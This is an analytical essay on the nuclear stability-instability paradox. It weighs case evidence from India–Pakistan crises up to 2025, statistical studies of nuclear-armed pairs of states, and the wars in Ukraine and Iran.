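The evidence from Kargil gives some support to both the red-line model and brinkmanship. As the red-line model predicts, India won with more troops and guns, inside a limit that both sides could recognize. India's official inquiry similarly concluded that nuclear weapons had left room for conventional fighting up to some threshold and that Pakistan had exploited it. But Jalil Jilani, a senior official in Pakistan's foreign ministry, described the logic of brinkmanship when he told Kapur that a conventional conflict could always "get out of hand" and that this had deterred India.

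Pakistani planners could have relied on both models at once if they thought that seizing some mountain heights was safe but that an Indian invasion in response would not be. Anyone testing the two models on Kargil therefore has to specify whose decision and which attack they are trying to explain.

### The crisis of 2001–02

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed two groups based in Pakistan and massed about 500,000 troops along the border and the Line of Control, its largest mobilization ever. It demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty wanted men and stop the infiltration into Kashmir. Pervez Musharraf, the general who had seized power in Pakistan in 1999, promised in January 2002 that nobody would use Pakistani soil for terrorism. In May attackers killed more than thirty people at an Indian army camp at Kaluchak, most of them soldiers' relatives. India prepared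 to invade but never did, and began withdrawing its troops in October.

Ganguly again credits nuclear deterrence for India's restraint. India lacked the mobile forces and night-vision equipment for quick raids on militant camps, but it had a full invasion force in place and did not use it. Kapur also mentions nuclear risk, along with the toll of a conventional war, the loss of surprise, and India's wish not to anger the United States, which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

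Infiltration declined after the crisis, and in 2003 the two armies agreed on a ceasefire along the Line of Control. According to Cohen, fear of an imminent nuclear war may have made Musharraf more moderate, as it had Khrushchev after the Cuban missile crisis. On this account the paradox applies to South Asia, but its effects do not last, because leaders who have come close to nuclear war become more careful.

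Kapur instead attributes the same improvement to foreign pressure on Pakistan to curb terrorism, India's renewed willingness to discuss Kashmir, and Pakistan's embarrassment over the nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan, who had sold weapons technology abroad. Indian leaders had also begun to threaten limited war. Malik told Kapur that "Kargil showed the way", meaning that if Pakistan could fight below the nuclear level, so could India. George Fernandes, the defence minister during the crisis, reasoned that a nuclear exchange might kill part of India's population but could wipe out Pakistan.

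Even if Cohen is right about Musharraf, later leaders may not share the caution he learned. Musharraf resigned in August 2008. That November, gunmen from the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba killed 166 people in Mumbai, though India and Pakistan dispute how far Pakistani officials were involved.

### From commandos to cruise missiles

India did not attack Pakistan after the Mumbai attacks. But South Asian Voices (2025) describes India's 25-year search for ways to punish Pakistan militarily. One was a doctrine called Cold Start, under which the army would quickly seize some territory and use it to bargain. Since 2016, under Prime Minister Narendra Modi, India has retaliated for three attacks, each time with more force.

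| Attack | People killed | India's military response |
|---|---|---|
| **Mumbai, November 2008** | 166 | None |
| **Uri, September 2016** | 19 soldiers | Raids across the Line of Control |
| **Pulwama, February 2019** | 40 paramilitary troops | An air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory |
| **Pahalgam, April 2025** | 26, mostly tourists | Four days of missile, drone and artillery strikes |

Pakistan denied that India's 2016 raids had taken place, so it did not have to retaliate. In 2019 it sent aircraft against Indian Kashmir the day after India's airstrike and shot down an Indian jet, then returned the captured pilot.

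Most of what outsiders know about the 2025 conflict comes from unreliable claims by the two governments. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary tries to sort through them. India blamed Pakistan for the Pahalgam killings, and Pakistan denied involvement. India published little evidence, but most foreign governments accepted the accusation because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants.

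Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure. Five were in Pakistani Kashmir and four in Punjab, Pakistan's political and economic heartland. India had not attacked so deep in Punjab since 1971. It avoided military targets and called the strikes "non-escalatory", but within hours Pakistan had shot down several Indian aircraft, perhaps as many as four.

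According to NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, Pakistan sent drones against Indian bases in 15 places that night, and the next day fired missiles and drones at 36 locations. India attacked Pakistani radars and air defences, and by 10 May it was also striking air bases. That evening the two armies used their hotline to agree on a ceasefire, after diplomacy in which the United States played a large part.

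The May 2025 conflict killed fewer than 200 people. For the first time, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India, and both sent attack drones against each other. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls it the worst direct violence between the two countries since Kargil. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) calls it the most severe confrontation since 1971. Whether it was more severe than Kargil depends on the measure. Kargil killed at least five times as many people, but the 2025 strikes reached far more of both countries.

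### An unsettled ceasefire

The ceasefire has largely held, despite small clashes along the Line of Control. In July 2026 Indian troops fired at suspicious movement in the Rajouri district, and Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir* reported small-arms fire from the other side. The Indian channel NDTV described the incident as the first major breach since May 2025, as cited in Kunitsyna's Russian report for Vesti (2026). Indian soldiers opened fire again in neighbouring Poonch on 16 November, according to IANS's *Army opens fire after suspicious movement along LoC in J&K's Poonch* (2026).

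The more serious dispute is about water. The day after the Pahalgam attack, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, a 1960 agreement that gives Pakistan the three western rivers, which carry about 80% of the river system's water. Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026) reports that India has stopped sharing river data and is building dams and canals to keep more water. Pakistan has said it would treat any attempt to stop its water as an act of war. The two countries were still arguing about this at the UN Security Council on 18 November 2026.

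The suspension complicates Kapur's theory, in which India wants to keep things as they are and Pakistan wants to change them. India is now changing, without force, an arrangement that lasted through three wars. A nuclear threat would be far out of proportion to a new canal, as an American one would have been to a Soviet arms shipment to Angola.

Former diplomats on both sides want more contact. Nirupama Rao, a former Indian foreign secretary, writes in The Straits Times' *India-Pakistan ties* (2026) that relations are perhaps colder than at almost any time since 1947. Chaudhry, a former Pakistani foreign secretary, argues in *How do Pakistan and India go from conflict to dialogue?* (2026) that the two countries urgently need ways to defuse tension during crises because they keep fighting below the nuclear level. Singh reports in *What's Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation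 Sindoor* (2026) that an unofficial channel between the two countries has quietly reopened.

### Did Pakistan's nuclear shield fail in 2025?

The 2025 conflict seems to count against the idea that nuclear weapons protect a weaker challenger. India struck cities in Punjab and hit air bases, and Pakistan made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. Two days after the ceasefire, Modi said India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail".

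But Kapur had claimed only that nuclear danger would deter a full-scale war, and India didn't attempt one in 2025. Its army had fought its way to the edge of Lahore in 1965, but this time it sent no ground forces across the border. This suggests that Pakistan's nuclear weapons still deter an invasion, but not missile and drone strikes.

It may never have had one against such strikes. In 2002 India lacked the equipment for quick raids, and according to the Stimson Center paper, several of the weapons used in 2025 were in neither country's arsenal as recently as 2019. Cruise missiles and armed drones let India punish Pakistan without occupying any of it. Indian leaders had also grown more confident, judging by what Malik and Fernandes told Kapur. These changes explain the timing better than nuclear weapons alone, because both countries had nuclear weapons in 2002 and 2008 and India did not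 strike in either year.

McClafferty's 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers support the red-line model. Both sides believed that they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first, so they took greater risks with conventional ones. But the interviewees spoke after a crisis that had ended well, which may have made it seem more controllable than it was. The Stimson Center paper finds that the two sides sometimes surprised each other, and probably saw some responses as escalation when they were meant to be proportionate.

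The attack on the Nur Khan air base shows how this could go wrong. The base is near Islamabad and, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, just over a mile from the military body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the strike left Pakistan no option but to retaliate. Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the strike as more dangerous than India intended. He warned both countries against concluding that they can fight without the conflict going nuclear.

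The lower levels of the rivalry have become more violent since 2016, if "more violent" means farther-reaching strikes with more powerful weapons. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) describes the 2025 crisis as a significant expansion of conventional conflict below the nuclear threshold. Measured by deaths, however, the rivalry is less violent than it was in 1965 and 1971, when each war killed thousands of soldiers. The paradox allows for both trends, but the decline in deaths would also fit a simpler theory in which nuclear weapons make everyone more careful.

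Further escalation is not automatic. After the 2025 conflict, India announced that it would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war, but it did not strike Pakistan when a car bomb killed more than ten people near the Red Fort in Delhi that November. The next crisis may depend partly on what each country believes about the last one. Both governments declared victory in the May 2025 crisis, and *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) compares their conflicting accounts of it. If Indian leaders think their missiles forced Pakistan to stop, and Pakistani leaders think their air force humbled India, both have reason to expect to win again.

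## What do statistical studies of nuclear rivals show?

The Kashmir uprising began at about the time India and Pakistan got the bomb, so no one can tell from their history alone how nuclear weapons affect a rivalry. Statistical studies instead compare many pairs of states, called dyads. Since 2009, political scientists using much the same records have disagreed about whether nuclear weapons make small conflicts between nuclear states more common, make them rarer, or make no reliable difference. Much of the disagreement comes from deciding which pairs to compare, because very few pairs consist of two nuclear states with something to fight about.

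### Forty-four nuclear pairs

Most of these studies draw on the Militarized Interstate Dispute dataset, which lists occasions when one government threatened, displayed or used force against another, including wars. Each observation is a dyad-year, meaning one pair of countries in one year, so India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2000 count as two observations. Bailo and Goldsmith assembled 566,221 dyad-years from 1954 to 2010 and gave each one a conflict score.

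For each state in a dispute, let h be 1 if it took no military action, 2 if it threatened, displayed or used force, and 3 if it was at war. Let f stand for its battle deaths, from 0 for none and 1 for up to 25, to 6 for 1,000 or more. The state's score works out as

h + f / (h + 1).

The pair's score is the sum of the two states' scores minus 2, or 0 in a year without a dispute. A border clash that kills a few soldiers on each side scores about 2.7. Bailo and Goldsmith describe the scale as running from 0 to 6, but a war that kills at least 1,000 on each side scores 7, the highest value in their data.

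Pairs of states averaged 0.01 on this scale when neither had nuclear weapons, 0.04 when one did, and 0.25 when both did. Nuclear pairs thus had about 25 times as much conflict as non-nuclear ones, which at first seems to support the paradox strongly.

The comparison is misleading because most non-nuclear pairs have no reason to fight. Bailo and Goldsmith mention Botswana and Costa Rica, which would be unlikely to go to war whatever weapons they had. About 99.5% of dyad-years in the data score zero. Including thousands of such pairs makes the non-nuclear world look very peaceful. It also makes the results look more precise than they are, because the sample is enormous but hardly any of it is relevant to the question.

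The average for nuclear pairs has a different weakness, because a few pairs account for most of the conflict. Of the 44 pairs, 25 had no disputes while both states were nuclear, and some of these were allies, such as Britain and France. India and Pakistan, by contrast, averaged 3.54 over 21 years. Judging by the published averages, five pairs account for roughly 85% of the conflict: India and Pakistan, the United States and China, the United States and Russia (including the Soviet Union), the United States and Pakistan, and Russia and China. General claims about nuclear pairs therefore rest largely on these five, three of which include the United States.

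A government that expects to fight a dangerous neighbour also has more reason to build the bomb, so rivalry can cause both the weapons and the fighting. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009), a study of all international crises from 1945 to 2000, found a sign of this. States with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises, even before they had weapons that could embolden them. However, a programme can also provoke a crisis if a rival threatens to destroy it. The study found that finished weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred, but that the opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to turn to violence.

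### An effect of 2.7 million

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) did more than any other study to give the paradox statistical support. Rauchhaus separated low-level disputes from wars, which earlier arguments had often treated as one category, and compared nuclear pairs with all other pairs of states. When both states had nuclear weapons, war was much less likely, but lower-intensity disputes were more likely. When only one did, both disputes and wars were more likely. Rauchhaus took these findings together as support for the paradox.

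But the estimated drop in the odds of war was implausibly large. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) reports that the earlier work implied nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars.

The past eighty years don't provide enough evidence to support such a number. Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals without nuclear weapons had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going to war in any given year. Bailo and Goldsmith's data contain 1,115 dyad-years in which both states had nuclear weapons. At that rate, there would be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no war in all those years, even if nuclear weapons had no effect. When a group has had no wars, a standard regression can't put an upper limit on the estimated effect. A thousandfold reduction in the risk of war fits the data about as well as a millionfold reduction, so a very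 large estimate can result from having too few cases.

Results can also depend heavily on a single coding decision. The Kargil fighting killed just over 1,000 people, and the usual threshold for a war is 1,000 deaths. A study may therefore find one war between pairs of nuclear-armed states or none, depending on whether the researcher counts Kargil.

Bell and Miller repeated the analysis with what they considered more appropriate methods, including accounting for each pair's earlier conflicts. Their data covered 1945 to 2000, as Bailo and Goldsmith note in E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox*. The differences between nuclear pairs and other pairs in wars and in low-level conflict were no longer statistically significant. This removed the evidence for both halves of the paradox, but it did not show that both effects are zero, because with so few nuclear pairs a fairly large effect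 could easily fail to reach significance.

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, in pairs where only one state had nuclear weapons. They thought the more likely explanation was that states expand their interests once they have nuclear weapons and so get into more quarrels, rather than that the weapons protect a weak state when it attacks a stronger non-nuclear neighbour. If they are right, a new nuclear power could cause trouble for non-nuclear countries even if it had no nuclear rival.

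### The same states before and after

Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, soon showed that this finding about one-sided pairs depended heavily on including every pair of states and pooling them in a single regression. A pooled regression treats all pairs as comparable after adjusting for the differences the researcher has measured. But the United States may quarrel with many countries because of its wealth, alliances or history, and if the adjustment misses any of these, the regression can wrongly attribute the quarrels to nuclear weapons.

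Suh used methods that better accounted for such differences and found that the emboldening effect was not robust. Suh did find a robust deterrent effect, with other states less likely to target nuclear-armed states in military disputes. In a plain-language summary, *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, Suh adds that nuclear states were less likely to be involved in disputes whether or not their opponent also had nuclear weapons. Suh suggests that a threat to use nuclear weapons is more credible when a state is defending its own territory than when it is seizing another's.

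Suh's work mainly tests whether nuclear weapons make their owner more aggressive towards everybody. The paradox concerns two nuclear states facing each other, so it could hold even if nuclear weapons had no such general effect. But the paradox would be hard to reconcile with fewer disputes between nuclear opponents.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear Weapons and Low-Level Military Conflict*, reached a different result on this point. They compared how often each country was a target before and after it got nuclear weapons, and left out countries that never got them, such as Botswana and Costa Rica. They also removed the effects of anything fixed about each country, such as its location, and of anything that affected all countries in the same year, such as the end of the Cold War.

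Acquiring nuclear weapons reduced the risk that a non-nuclear state would start a dispute with the new nuclear power, but it did not seem to deter low-level disputes started by other nuclear states. This fits one part of Snyder's reasoning, that a nuclear threat stops deterring small attacks once the attacker can retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own. The paradox also requires small attacks to become more common, which this finding does not show.

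Comparing the same country before and after it gets the bomb reduces the problem that rivalry can cause both the bomb and the fighting, but doesn't eliminate it. The comparison controls for what is fixed about the country, but not for a growing threat. A country's enemies can become more dangerous just as it finishes its bomb, and this may even be why it hurried to finish.

### Does having the bomb mean having a stable balance?

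All the studies so far divide states into those with nuclear weapons and those without, whereas Snyder compared stable nuclear balances with unstable ones. In these datasets, a pair of states typically counts as nuclear from the year the second state gets the bomb, when that state's arsenal is likely to be small and exposed. The United States and the Soviet Union became a nuclear pair in 1949, years before the Soviet Union could be sure of retaliating against American cities.

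Averaging the early years of a nuclear rivalry with the later ones can therefore hide the effect. Suppose two rivals have ten border clashes per decade before either has nuclear weapons. In the first decade after both acquire them, fear of a first strike keeps them careful, and they have five. In the next decade, when both arsenals could survive a first strike, they have fifteen. The average for the two nuclear decades is still ten, so a study that only compared the years before and after the rivals acquired the weapons would find no effect, even though clashes tripled as the balance became stable.

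*Nuclear weapons, existential threats, and the stability-instability paradox* (Early and Asal, 2018) comes closer to Snyder's comparison because it covers only pairs of nuclear states, from 1950 to 2001. It measures how far each state could threaten the other's existence, using the Nuclear Annihilation Threat Index developed in *Nuclear Weapons and Existential Threats* (Asal and Early, 2014). A large arsenal aimed at a small, crowded country is a greater threat to national survival than a few bombs aimed at a country the size of a continent.

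They found that being able to threaten another state's existence made a potential attacker more willing to use force against it, especially under the conditions the paradox describes. But facing such a threat did not deter a state from attacking, which is a strange result for a theory of deterrence. If leaders ignore an opponent's power to destroy them, it is hard to see why their own power to destroy the opponent should make them bolder.

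This is probably the best statistical evidence for Snyder's version of the paradox, but the study draws on the same few dozen pairs of states as the others, and only a handful of those pairs are serious rivals. An arsenal that could destroy a country also might not survive an attack. Two states with large but exposed missile forces would score high on a measure of existential threat, even though their balance would be dangerously unstable. A direct test would need to measure how much of each arsenal would survive a first strike and what the two governments believed about this at the time.

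### India and Pakistan without the bomb

Bailo and Goldsmith tried to avoid irrelevant comparisons by studying a few rivalries one at a time. They wanted to know how much India and Pakistan would have fought after 1990 if they had not both had nuclear weapons. No other pair of countries is similar enough to show this, so they built an artificial pair with a method called synthetic control.

The method compares the real pair with a weighted average of other pairs, leaving out any in which both states are nuclear. If one pair scores 4 for conflict in a given year and another scores 1, an average that is two-thirds the first and one-third the second scores 3. A computer chooses the weights that best match the real pair in the years before both states had nuclear weapons, then applies the same weights to the later years. If the real pair has more conflict than the average only after the second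 state gets the bomb, the gap is the estimated effect.

Bailo and Goldsmith chose candidates for each mixture from 17 to 27 pairs with a similar record of conflict. They matched the pairs on 21 characteristics, including trade, alliances, forms of government, military strength and the number of years since the last dispute. Because disputes come in bursts, they averaged the conflict score over five years.

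Only three nuclear rivalries had long enough records from before the bomb: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. If the paradox holds for nuclear rivals in general, conflict should have risen in all three. On Bailo and Goldsmith's reading of Powell's model, it should have risen between India and Pakistan and between North Korea and the United States, where the weaker side cared more about the dispute. It should have fallen between China and India, since in the researchers' judgment neither country cared much about their border.

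| Real pair | Both nuclear from | Main ingredients of the synthetic pair | Typical error before that date | Conflict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **India–Pakistan** | 1990 | Egypt–Israel 57%, Greece–Turkey 32%, Nicaragua–Costa Rica 11% | 0.64 | Well above the synthetic pair |
| **China–India** | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica 53%, Greece–Turkey 35%, Honduras–El Salvador 12% | 1.03 | Close to the synthetic pair, both near zero |
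| **North Korea–United States** | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia 35%, Greece–Turkey 29%, Yugoslavia–Turkey 18%, China–Thailand 17% | 1.20 | Below the synthetic pair |

Conflict rose clearly in only one of the three pairs, India and Pakistan. The general paradox therefore held in one case out of three, and the narrower prediction of more conflict in one out of two. Bailo and Goldsmith concluded that their results cast doubt on the theory.

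Even the India–Pakistan result is less solid than the size of the gap suggests. Egypt and Israel, who fought several wars and then signed a peace treaty in 1979, make up more than half of the synthetic pair. The estimate of how India and Pakistan would have behaved without the bomb is therefore based partly on a rivalry whose governments had made peace, for reasons unrelated to South Asia. The Kashmir uprising also affected the real pair but not the synthetic one, and it came at almost the same time as the bomb, so synthetic control cannot separate their effects.

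The rise shows that conflict became more frequent, which agrees with the history of the Line of Control, but it does not show that the fighting became larger. The scale gives the same score for deaths to any war in which a state loses at least 1,000 people, so it rates Kargil much like the far bloodier wars of 1965 and 1971. The five-year average is higher for Kargil because it followed years of steady clashes, while the earlier wars followed quiet years.

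### A thaw, a short record and a sunken ship

Bad timing affects the China–India comparison in the opposite direction. Bailo and Goldsmith count India as a nuclear state from 1988, the year Rajiv Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, visited Beijing and largely resolved a border dispute that had flared up in the mid-1980s. The thaw could have hidden any increase in small clashes that nuclear weapons caused. The prediction of a fall is also hard to test, because the synthetic pair's score was already close to zero, the lowest possible.

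The data end in 2010, ten years before Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in the Galwan valley. At least 20 Indians and four Chinese died, mostly in hand-to-hand fighting. By the formula above, the official death tolls would give the pair a score of about 2.7 for 2020, up from near zero. The clash alone does not prove that nuclear weapons caused it, and 32 years is a long delay. But the data stop too early to support the claim that the rivalry between China and India stayed calm under mutual deterrence.

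For North Korea and the United States, the data cover only four years after North Korea got the bomb, from 2007 to 2010. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was small, and it could not then have been confident of hitting an American city after an American attack. Bailo and Goldsmith acknowledge that it did not convincingly show it could put a warhead on a missile until 2013. The balance was therefore unstable by Snyder's definition, and the theory would predict no extra conflict. Bailo and Goldsmith also examined the years after 2010, without statistics, and found missile launches and threats but nothing like the deadly incidents of the late 1960s.

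The fit is loose in both cases, so an effect would have to be large to stand out. Before the bomb, the typical error was about 60% of the normal year-to-year variation in the conflict score for China and India, and slightly more for North Korea and the United States. These percentages understate how loose the fit is, because the errors are in five-year averages, which vary less than yearly scores.

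Three other rivalries had too few years before the bomb for synthetic control, so Bailo and Goldsmith could only plot their conflict over time. Conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union rose after America got the bomb in 1945, did not clearly jump again when the Soviet Union got its own, and eventually declined. The United States and China show a similar pattern. The rivalry between China and the Soviet Union fits the paradox better, since conflict grew substantially after China got the bomb in 1964. However, it subsided after two decades and was not much worse than before 1949.

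There are so few cases that each new clash changes the evidence substantially. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* counted only two times when the forces of two nuclear states had fought each other: the Chinese–Soviet border conflict of 1969 and Kargil. Indian and Chinese troops have since fought hand to hand in 2020 and again, without deaths, in 2022. Nautilus Institute's *ESCALATION DYNAMICS UNDER THE NUCLEAR SHADOW* lists crises between India and Pakistan in 2016, 2019 and 2025, all too late for the studies described here to include. The count of two also leaves out the Soviet pilots who secretly fought Americans in the Korean War, when both countries already had nuclear weapons.

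### Conflict that the pairs leave out

In March 2010 the South Korean warship Cheonan sank with the loss of 46 sailors, almost certainly after an attack by a North Korean submarine. For North Korea and the United States, the dataset records a use of force by one and a show of force by the other. Their conflict score for the year is 2, the same as for two armies that face each other across a border without fighting, because the score counts only the pair's own losses and no Americans or North Koreans died.

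This gap matters most for the claim that deterrence moves conflict into other people's countries. If a nuclear state arms rebels in its rival's client state, the dataset may record no conflict between the two rivals that year. It may also record none between the first state and the client, since the rebels are not a government's army.

Atwell and Logan (2026) argue in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that earlier studies got mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict. They added a measure of it to the existing data and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. In an interview for Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, they discussed forms of indirect conflict such as proxy wars, help for foreign armies, covert action and cyber operations.

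Their study provides the most direct statistical support for the outward version of the paradox. It would also explain why Bell and Miller found no increase in direct clashes while the superpowers were arming opposite sides in Angola and Afghanistan. The main worry is again about which pairs to compare. Most proxy wars need money, weapons and foreign contacts. Great powers have plenty of all three, and several of the nuclear states are great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union might have armed each other's enemies around the world even without nuclear weapons, and they had begun to do so before they were mutually vulnerable.

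A higher rate of indirect conflict between nuclear rivals is consistent with the claim that mutual deterrence permits such conflict. It does not show that rivals substitute indirect conflict for direct conflict, because direct conflict would also have to fall. Data on pairs of states could show indirect conflict rising as direct conflict falls, but not that one had replaced the other.

Data on conflict between rivals also cannot show whether third countries ended up worse off. A proxy war counts as one indirect conflict whether it kills 500 people or 500,000, unless the data also include deaths in the country where it is fought. To test whether rivals moved their conflict to other countries, a researcher would have to track those countries as well as the rivals. The study might compare deaths in places where two nuclear states competed, before and after those states became mutually vulnerable,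 with deaths in similar places where neither had an interest. Even then, the comparison could be biased, because the rivals chose where to compete and often chose countries that were already at war.

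## Does the paradox explain the war in Ukraine and the danger over Taiwan?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the largest war in Europe since 1945. Data on pairs of nuclear rivals can easily leave out such a war, because Russia is fighting a country that the United States has armed, not the United States itself. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, but no foreign power promised to fight for it. It therefore belonged to the periphery, even though it borders four NATO members.

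### Why the war stayed in Ukraine

Maeda argues in *Modern Warfare and the Nuclear Shadow* that Russia's nuclear weapons shield its army from Western intervention while it fights Ukraine. Russia's conventional forces are much weaker than NATO's, so a Western intervention could probably have driven them back. But that weakness also makes Russia's nuclear threats more believable, just as Pakistan's conventional weakness makes its threats more believable.

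NATO's deterrent protects Ukraine's supply lines in a similar way. Western weapons reach Ukraine overland, many of them through the airport at Rzeszów in south-eastern Poland. Russia would have good military reasons to bomb the airport, but Poland is a NATO member, and an attack could bring the United States into the war. Kurita suggests that Russia may know that the United States distinguishes between treaty allies and marginal partners, which would explain why Russia invaded Ukraine but no NATO country.

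Leaders' words and actions in 2022 fit this account. On the day of the invasion, President Vladimir Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. A few days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert. In March President Joe Biden refused to send American forces or impose a no-fly zone, saying that "direct conflict between NATO and Russia is World War III". When a missile killed two people in Poland that November, Warsaw and Washington calmly announced that Ukrainian air defences had fired it.

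### Which threats worked?

Russia's threats did much less to stop Western weapons, or to keep Ukraine from attacking territory that Russia called its own.

| Date | What Ukraine or its supporters did | What Russia did next |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2022** | Ukraine retook the city of Kherson, which Russia had annexed six weeks earlier | Withdrew its troops across the Dnipro river |
| **Early 2023** | Western governments promised Ukraine modern tanks | Announced that it would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus |
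| **August 2024** | Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region, using Western armoured vehicles | Brought in North Korean troops |
| **November 2024** | The United States let Ukraine fire long-range American missiles into Russia | Lowered its stated threshold for nuclear use and fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at Ukraine |
| **June 2025** | Ukrainian drones hit nuclear-capable bombers at bases deep inside Russia | Launched large conventional missile and drone attacks |

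The attack on the bombers came close to meeting one of Russia's published conditions for nuclear use, an attack on military sites whose loss would undermine its ability to retaliate. But Russia kept its second-strike capability, because its missiles and submarines could still have destroyed any attacker.

Maeda explains the mixed record by distinguishing deterrence from compellence, which means forcing an opponent to do something, such as end its arms deliveries. A threat of nuclear war over a shipment of tanks is hard to believe because the punishment would be so disproportionate. The threats probably still slowed the deliveries. The Biden administration released heavier weapons one type at a time, which let it watch Russia's reaction to each, although limited stocks and factory capacity also slowed it.

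Nuclear weapons thus seem to have kept NATO from sending troops but not from sending weapons. Even this is hard to prove, because the United States had other reasons to stay out. In December 2021, before the invasion, Biden had ruled out sending American troops unilaterally. In a poll the following April, no more than 22% of Americans wanted to send troops to fight the Russians, though the pollsters did not ask whether nuclear weapons were the reason for opposing it. Ukraine also defended itself better than most governments had expected, so its supporters could prevent a Russian victory without fighting. Maeda calls the analysis preliminary until Western governments release their internal documents.

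Russia has taken some hostile action on NATO territory. About twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. That November an explosion damaged a Polish railway line that carries supplies to Ukraine, and the Polish government blamed Russian intelligence. These incidents were small or deniable, as Kurita would expect from a weaker challenger that wants to avoid open war with a stronger alliance.

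By late 2026 the fighting had intensified without spreading. The Israeli news site ynet reported in November that the front line had almost stopped moving while air attacks were reaching record levels. On the night of 7 November Russia fired 36 ballistic missiles at Ukraine, which intercepted only four. *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Volodymyr Zelensky is willing to freeze the war on the current lines, but Russia wants about 6,000 square kilometres more.

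Talks in Abu Dhabi in November produced an agreement in principle to exchange 1,000 prisoners from each side. But Dixon and Beznosiuk (2026) report in *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027* that the Russian negotiators said they had no mandate even to discuss ending strikes on Ukraine's energy grid. American, European and Ukrainian officials met in early December to agree on a position for further talks, according to Fenbert (2026) in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*. Culverwell (2026) reports in *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails* that CIA Director John Ratcliffe thinks Putin may have to consider diplomacy if the offensive fails.

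### Did nuclear weapons embolden Russia?

In a 2022 article for E-International Relations, Bailo and Goldsmith argued that policymakers should ignore the paradox when thinking about Ukraine. They said that the statistical evidence for it is weak and that ordinary deterrence theory already explains why NATO and Russia avoid fighting each other. The paradox also implies that Russia invaded because it trusted deterrence to hold, which we cannot infer from NATO's restraint after the invasion.

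Bailo and Goldsmith also complained that the theory leads to contradictory advice. Andrew Kydd had used it to argue that the war would probably stay limited, since the paradox freed Russia to invade and the West to send weapons, as long as Russian and Western forces did not fight each other. Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson had used it to warn that two powers in a nuclear stalemate might be more willing to escalate with conventional weapons, perhaps after a Russian attack on Western supply lines. Bailo and Goldsmith objected that neither Snyder nor Powell says where a low level of conflict ends and a higher one begins. They added that the Indian and Pakistani armies had fought each other directly at Kargil, so the theory could not be the source of Kydd's rule against direct fighting.

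More than four years later, Kydd's forecast has held up better, because NATO and Russian armies are still not at war. But both forecasts were compatible with the theory, so Kydd's better record does little to confirm it.

Their alternative also has a weakness. They argued that conventional deterrence should make the weaker side cautious, and in 2022 they thought Russia was acting cautiously. Yet Russia had just invaded a country whose supporters had far stronger armies than Russia's, which it could do only if it expected them to stay out. Putin's warning on the first day suggests that he counted on nuclear weapons to keep them out, though he may also have expected to take Kyiv before anyone could react.

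Mutual vulnerability had existed for about half a century by 2022, so it cannot explain why Russia invaded that year. Maeda accepts this and calls the paradox's effect "only facilitative", meaning it weakens a restraint without supplying a motive. The Japanese scholar Watanabe Masayuki had argued that the paradox did not cause the 2014 crisis over Crimea, because Russia acted to keep Ukraine from moving closer to the European Union. Maeda replies that a state can have such a motive and also be freer to act on it because of the paradox.

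This defence makes the paradox more plausible but harder to test. As Maeda notes, the right comparison is with a Russia whose nuclear balance with the United States was unstable, and no such Russia existed in 2022. The war gives some support to the permission claim but almost none to the substitution claim, because Russia wanted control of Ukraine itself and was not looking for somewhere to fight NATO.

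### Does the paradox extend to Iran?

In *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling* (2026), Park, a South Korean army officer and researcher, tries to extend the paradox to wars in which one side has no nuclear weapons. Park argues that deterrence between nuclear-armed patrons puts a ceiling on wars that involve their clients. Neither patron will risk a clash with the other, so the fighting below the ceiling can be intense. Park thinks a rigid ceiling also makes the war in Ukraine longer, because neither side can escalate far enough to end it.

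Park's other main example is Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. Israel has nuclear weapons, though it does not officially acknowledge them, and Iran had none. Park argues that Israel's arsenal gave it the confidence to ignore American calls for restraint, and that Israel could expect Russia, Iran's partner, to stay out for fear of clashing with the United States.

Russia had simpler reasons to stay out. It had signed a partnership treaty with Iran that January, but the treaty contained no promise of mutual defence, and the war in Ukraine was already straining Russia's army. The United States joined Israel's attack and bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, which weakens the claim that Israel was acting independently of Washington.

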